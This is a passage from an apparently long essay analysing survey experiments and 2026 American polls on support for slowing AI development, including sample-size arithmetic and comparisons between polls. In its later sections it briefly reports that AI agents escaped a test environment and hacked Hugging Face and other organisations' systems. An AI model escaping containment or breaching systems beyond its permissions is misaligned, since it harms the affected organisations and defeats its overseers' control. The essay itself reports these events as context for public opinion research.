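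But the drawbacks of regulation can include paperwork or higher prices as well as a delayed cure. An argument about these drawbacks also bears directly on the policy, whereas an argument about AI's benefits affects support only if readers realize that the policy would delay those benefits. A message about cancer drugs might therefore have no effect unless it explains that a pause would delay them.

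People can also learn about AI's benefits by using it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom used generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and did not feel more at risk from it personally. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Liking AI more evidently didn't make them want government to do less, though supporting social policy is very different from supporting a slowdown of AI.

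Advocacy groups also run tests, usually to find out which messages get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern than extinction does. They work for organisations that want the public to mobilise, and mobilising is more demanding than supporting a policy. Someone who would never march about extinction might still tell a pollster they support a pause.

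Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants registered their reactions to messages on AI risk. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the recent escape of an OpenAI model that hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophe. It appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. But the story was designed to win support for safety guardrails, and because it combined ordinary harms with catastrophe, the result can't show which of them persuaded people.

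### Choosing between safety and innovation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a choice experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of policy proposals. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed for innovation or safety, whether it put governments or companies in charge, and whether its rules were national or international.

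People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gap for either of the other features, and it was similar for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. It was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, smaller in India, and not statistically significant in China.

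With a 12-point gap, many people still chose the innovation proposal, and choosing safety didn't require accepting any delay. "Innovation" is also vague. It could bring to mind a cancer drug or a slightly better phone, and the proposals didn't specify how much of either people would give up. Those who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but this is a correlation, since the experiment didn't randomly assign how risky people thought AI was.

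A choice experiment on slowing AI could describe benefits and harms with amounts instead of labels. Each proposal might state how many years it would delay a new cancer drug, how much income the average household would forgo, and how far it would lower the chance of extinction. Suppose each year of delay made people 6 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, and each percentage-point cut in extinction risk made them 9 points more likely to choose it. The average participant would then accept a delay of about a year and a half to cut the risk by one point.

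These are the quantities in the rule for when waiting is worthwhile, so such an experiment would test the trade-off more directly than any question about "AI". It would show how people weigh the benefits and risks that researchers describe, but not what they expected beforehand. Many people also struggle to tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk, and might choose as if all small risks were the same.

### Crossing a benefit message with a catastrophe message

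People's existing beliefs matter more in a message experiment. The simplest suitable design has four groups. One reads a text about AI's benefits, another a text about catastrophe, a third both texts, and the fourth two unrelated texts of the same length. Everyone then answers questions about expected benefit, the chance of a catastrophe, how far slowing AI would reduce that chance, ordinary harms, and trust in AI companies. Finally, they say whether they want AI slowed.

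Researchers could use the three statements in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* for that last question. The database behind the review by Dreksler and colleagues contains about 1,800 other existing questions from 218 studies. The vast majority ask what people think about AI, not how they feel about it, so researchers might have to write a new question about liking AI.

The benefit text should lower support for slowing AI if expected benefit matters, and the catastrophe text should raise it if fear of catastrophe matters. Comparing the sizes of the two effects would not reliably show which belief matters more, because one text may just be more convincing. Each text may also change both beliefs, as texts about nuclear power and food preservatives did.

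Suppose the benefit text raises expected benefit by 1 point, lowers perceived catastrophe risk by 0.2 and lowers support for slowing by 0.16. The catastrophe text lowers expected benefit by 0.4, raises perceived risk by 0.8 and raises support by 0.28. Let *u* be the change in support caused by one more point of expected benefit, and *v* the change caused by one more point of perceived risk. Then

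1.0 × *u* − 0.2 × *v* = −0.16

−0.4 × *u* + 0.8 × *v* = 0.28.

The solution is *u* = −0.1 and *v* = 0.3, whereas the benefit text alone would have suggested −0.16 for *u*.

If people had just one feeling about AI, and the first text made it warmer while the second made it colder, the second equation would be a multiple of the first, and no sample would be large enough to separate *u* from *v*. The questions about trust and ordinary harms would help show whether the texts also affected support in other ways.

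The design can also test whether a pattern from research on GM food holds for AI. In that research, risk made less difference to people who saw no benefit. If the same is true of AI, the catastrophe text should add less to support for slowing AI among people who expect no benefit from it, because many of them already want it slowed. The text should therefore raise support more among people who have also read about the benefits, which statisticians call an interaction between the two texts.

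### How many people it would take

With the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed at each level of a message is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *e*², or 15.7 / *e*²,

where *e* is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.15, that is about 700 people with the message and 700 without. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference would be a little over 0.2 points.

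Crossing the two messages reduces the number of participants needed because each person counts in both comparisons, so 1,400 are enough to test both messages. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial on beliefs about AI and work, takes the same approach, assigning three features independently among 1,500 planned participants.

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the participants, so its standard error is twice as large.

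| Effect to detect | Size in standard deviations | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.15 | 1,400 |
| One message | 0.11 | 2,600 |
| Interaction | 0.15 | 5,600 |
| Interaction | 0.075 | 22,300 |

An interaction of 0.15 is large. For example, the catastrophe text would have to raise support by 0.225 standard deviations among people who had read about benefits and by only 0.075 among people who hadn't.

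Even 0.15 may be too high for a single message. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about extinction raised ratings of existential risk by at most 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is about 0.23 standard deviations if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2. In the AIMS survey, support for slowing AI was 0.49 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of perceived risk. If that relation were entirely causal, headlines like these would raise support by only about 0.11 standard deviations.

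Asking people about slowing AI both before and after the reading would reduce the number of participants needed. If the two answers correlated at 0.7, the first would account for about half the variation in the second, and the experiment would need half as many people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured policy support this way on a 0–100 scale and planned its sample of 1,500 to detect a difference of 3 points. But people who have just given an opinion may stick to it, or guess what the researchers hope to find. Asking for the first answer a week earlier would help with both problems.

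### Whether the effect lasts

Many message experiments measure opinions within minutes of participants reading the message. In the studies reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, participants answered the attitude questions again immediately after talking with an AI model or reading a message written by one. A change in opinion that fades within days would do little to explain why people have wanted AI slowed for years.

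Follow-up surveys are expensive because they need large samples. If an effect of 0.15 fell by half in a month, the second survey would need 5,600 people to detect what remained. If 30% of people dropped out between surveys, the first would need 8,000. Those who dropped out might also be the people who cared least about AI, in which case the rest would not represent the public well.

If an effect is short-lived, the text may have reminded people of something they already believed rather than changed their beliefs. The registered trial on work includes a way to study this. It puts the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…", which contains no argument or new fact, before some participants' questions. The crossed experiment could add a fifth group that reads a similar phrase about medical advances. If that phrase lowered support for slowing AI as much as the full text on benefits did,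 people probably already believed in the benefits but hadn't been thinking about them. This is quite possible, since few Americans mention medicine when Pew asks them why they rate AI's benefits high.

A failure to find an effect would be just as hard to interpret, because reading one text is very little exposure compared with years of news. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure might change opinions even if a single reading does not. Personal experience might also change them. Someone unmoved by a paragraph about future cancer drugs might still change their mind about a pause if one of those drugs cured their sister.

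## American polls of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online community where developers share AI software. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes several such incidents, in which agents from major technology companies breached the websites of businesses, research institutions and government agencies. In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its latest model over safety concerns. That same month, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly quit because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.

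This was a much stronger message about risk than any paragraph shown in an experiment, and it included little about AI's possible benefits. Three large polls followed within weeks.

| Poll | Dates in September | Adults | Result on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | Americans want AI slowed, and very few want it stopped |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to the 20th | 1,277 | Slowing AI would be good 55%, bad 13% |
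| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

(AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.)

Only the first two polls asked about slowing AI. A respondent could tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast and still oppose any law to slow it. About a third of respondents were unsure or didn't answer the Reuters/Ipsos question. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If they were asked about that news first, slowing AI may have seemed more respectable to them.

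### Slowing AI without stopping it

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) offers two reasons why so few people want AI stopped. Most respondents thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. CBS News infers these reasons from the overall totals. The explanation would be more convincing if respondents who thought AI could lead to breakthroughs were more likely than others to oppose stopping it, but CBS News doesn't report that comparison.

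The hope for cures fits the earlier distinction between having AI and having it sooner, since slowing AI would only delay the cures. Staying ahead of China is a different kind of benefit because it depends on relative speed. The United States could lose its lead if it slowed down alone, but it would keep whatever lead it had if both countries slowed down equally. People who want AI slowed and also want to beat China may be imagining an agreement between the two countries, or they may not have noticed that these goals can conflict.

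Support for beating China also looks weaker when people have to weigh it against another goal. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. A December 2025 Fox News poll found a similar split. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC had people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

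Those ratings show that many people care more about avoiding harm than about getting new technology sooner. They don't help separate fear of catastrophe from fear of ordinary harms, since people gave human control and workers about equal ratings. "Human control" is also as vague here as it was in the German survey.

The low-benefit explanation does not easily account for the CBS News results. On balance, respondents thought AI created more problems than it solved. Under the simple rule, a person who expects AI's yearly harm always to exceed its yearly benefit should want it stopped, because each further year makes things worse. Yet very few respondents wanted that. Perhaps they expected the balance to improve once AI was safer, or thought that stopping would leave the technology to China. In either case they saw something worth keeping, so "AI is useless" poorly summarizes what most supporters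 of slowing believe.

#### Job losses and pessimism

People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it, and concern about jobs was especially high among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. Fear of unemployment may have made people want restrictions, but a general dislike of AI or a belief that companies will keep the gains for themselves could produce the same pattern.

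Concern about jobs is much older than the hacking incidents. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

People's expectations for their own work are more mixed. In the September CBS News poll, more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder. But a job that AI makes easier can still be lost later. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% were worried in June that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work, and that this worry varied little by age, gender or education. So concern about employment includes people's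 own households, even if most people think their own job is safe for now.

### Benefits and risks rated one at a time

ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 about specific benefits and risks of AI. The results below come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share of adults |
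|---|---|
| *Say there is a high risk of* | |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |
| *Say there is a big chance of* | |
| Everyday tasks becoming easier | 34% |
| US dominance in AI technology | 30% |
| People becoming more productive | 20% |
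| Many new jobs | 13% |

This is some of the best recent evidence that Americans expect little from AI. At most, a little over a third of them expected any given benefit in the table, and 38% saw little or no chance that AI would make people more productive, although productivity is one of the main benefits its supporters promise. However, the reported list leaves out medicine, the area where the CBS News poll found optimism. The four listed benefits are also less exciting than a cure for cancer, so the table may understate how much people think they would lose by waiting.

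The figure for extinction is high, but "high risk" has no fixed meaning. Someone could reasonably call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk, but would hardly call a 5% chance of new jobs a "big chance". The two halves of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

The reported results don't include a question about slowing AI. On the closest question, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Since only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, at least 33% of adults must have wanted more regulation without seeing that risk as high.

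Respondents to the poll also rated AI worse for society than for themselves. While 57% said it was bad for society and 42% said it was good, they split evenly on whether it was good or bad for them (50% to 49%). The difference was wider in the spring Economist/YouGov poll (YouGov 2026), in which 37% expected a positive effect on their own lives and 35% a negative one, while 17% expected the effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely positive and 41% mostly or entirely negative. If low expected benefit does explain support for slowing AI, people probably have the benefit to society in mind.

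#### Overlaps in the spring poll

The same YouGov poll, from 29 May to 1 June, asked about pace and about several beliefs, so its totals again give the minimum overlap between answers. Overall, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed with a claim, adapted from Yudkowsky, that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. So at least 43% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly but did not endorse the claim, which is about two-thirds of those who thought it too fast. The claim is about near-certain doom, though, so someone who thinks the chance is one in five should also disagree with it.

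In the same poll, 65% agreed that AI would open up ways of doing things that we cannot even imagine today, a statement adapted from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. At least 30% of adults must have both agreed with this statement and thought AI was advancing too quickly, so they evidently didn't think AI was mere hype. Their agreement doesn't prove that they expected a large benefit, though, because a new way of doing things can be bad and people often agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them.

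#### People who use AI every day

A study by Just Capital, an organisation that studies how large companies behave, found that support for slowing AI was strongest among the heaviest AI users. Among daily users, 78% supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low expected benefit drove support for slowing AI, because the people who get the most from AI would then support slowing it least.

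Daily users probably expect more good from AI than other people do. In a March 2026 poll reported by YouGov (2026), 62% of people who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults. But regular use doesn't seem to remove worry. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

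The Just Capital result is hard to reconcile with the low-benefit explanation, but the question's wording may have contributed to it. Just Capital presents the slowdown as a way to build trust in AI. Daily users have a personal interest in reliable models and might see careful evaluation as an improvement to the product. A pause would also leave them the AI they already have. In the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier, a sizeable minority of daily users supported unrestricted development.

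### Whether the disclosures changed opinion

To find out whether the summer's news changed opinion, one would compare answers to the same question from before and after July. If support for slowing AI and fear of catastrophe had both risen while expected benefit stayed level, that would be some evidence for the catastrophe explanation. If expected benefit had also fallen, the affect heuristic would be a serious possibility, because a hacking incident does not make AI worse at finding drugs.

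A search in October 2026 found no pollster that had published answers to one question about slowing AI from both before and after the disclosures. Several had asked about its pace, and it is tempting to line up their figures:

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
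| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The figures for the two spring polls come from YouGov (2026) and YouGov, and the February figures come from Pew Research Center. The last two columns are calculations from the published percentages.

The share saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% between YouGov's two polls, which were less than three weeks apart. The likely reason is that about 12% of people in the second poll gave no opinion, while the answers in the first add up to 100% without a no-opinion group. Among people who gave an opinion, the share rose slightly, from 71% to 74%. Differences in the answer options can therefore change the headline figure more than many real changes in opinion would.

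The headline figures suggest that the disclosures made almost no difference, since AP-NORC's 64% is about the same as Pew's 63%. AP-NORC's result in the last column is different, probably because its question was about AI in the United States in particular. Four times as many people chose "too slow" as in any of the earlier polls. If the last column showed a real change in opinion, people would have become considerably more relaxed about AI just after learning that it had escaped and hacked other companies, which is hard to believe.

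Even with identical questions, a small change between polls would be hard to detect. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for the AP-NORC poll. If an earlier poll had the same margin, the margin for the change would be about 4.1 points (2.9 × √2).

The figures for benefit are even less comparable. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 11% said AI was having a positive effect on society. In the October ABC/*Post*/Ipsos poll, 42% said AI was good for society. Ipsos did the fieldwork for both, so the choice of polling firm can't explain the gap. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while almost everyone in the October poll took a position. The Reuters/Ipsos question was also about AI's current effect, and a person who thinks AI has done nothing for society yet could still expect a great deal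 from it in ten years.

Questions about catastrophe differ just as much, so their results don't show whether fear has risen or fallen. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In spring 2026, 22% agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone, and in October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

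#### Questions that pollsters did repeat

Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. If the August sample was about as large as September's, sampling error alone could easily produce a three-point rise. The August poll also came after the first disclosures, so even a real increase since then wouldn't show how the disclosures affected opinion.

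YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, reports both high expected benefit and growing concern in its headline. If that is right, concern can rise without people expecting less benefit from AI, which is some evidence against the idea that a single feeling determines both. But concern about AI isn't the same as support for slowing it, and the disclosures may not have caused the rise in concern.

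Americans' opinion of AI was already getting worse well before July. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. A rise between spring and autumn might therefore have happened anyway. Besides hearing that AI had hacked a company, people also heard the heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown, and many may have found that more persuasive.

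Some pollsters have earlier results they could still use as baselines. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys with the same core questions, one from February and March and one that ended on 19 July. In May, Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) found 35% agreeing that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 37% disagreeing. Repeating these questions now would give a fairer comparison, though a late one. The Swiss surveys before and after Fukushima were better designed because the same people answered both times.

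### Party and age

AP-NORC found a large party difference, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. A week earlier, CBS News had found that views did not closely follow partisanship. The party differences on pace were also small in YouGov's spring polls, at 77% to 68% in early May and 71% to 66% at the end of the month.

The parties may have moved apart over the summer. President Trump opposed slowing AI, saying it would give China an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, their opinion changed for a reason that has little to do with how much good or harm they expect from AI. But CBS News' statement covers views of AI in general, and YouGov's own September poll found a wide party gap on another question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. The polls may therefore disagree because they asked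 different questions.

The October poll shows why a party gap wouldn't settle the argument in any case:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% |
| Big chance of everyday tasks becoming easier | 29% | 42% |
| Big chance of many new jobs | 9% | 17% |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |

Democrats fear extinction from AI more than Republicans do, expect more ordinary harm from it, and expect less benefit. Any of these beliefs could explain why more Democrats think AI is developing too fast, so comparing the two parties can't show which one does.

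Age doesn't settle the question either, because the polls conflict. In AP-NORC's poll, 70% of adults under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But in YouGov's poll from the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 said the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. The two polls divide the ages differently, so people in their thirties and early forties may account for some of the contrast. Young people may also have changed their minds. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that their concern was rising and that they feared for jobs. Even without an opinion about extinction, a 24-year-old looking for a first office job has a reason to want AI slowed that a retired person doesn't.
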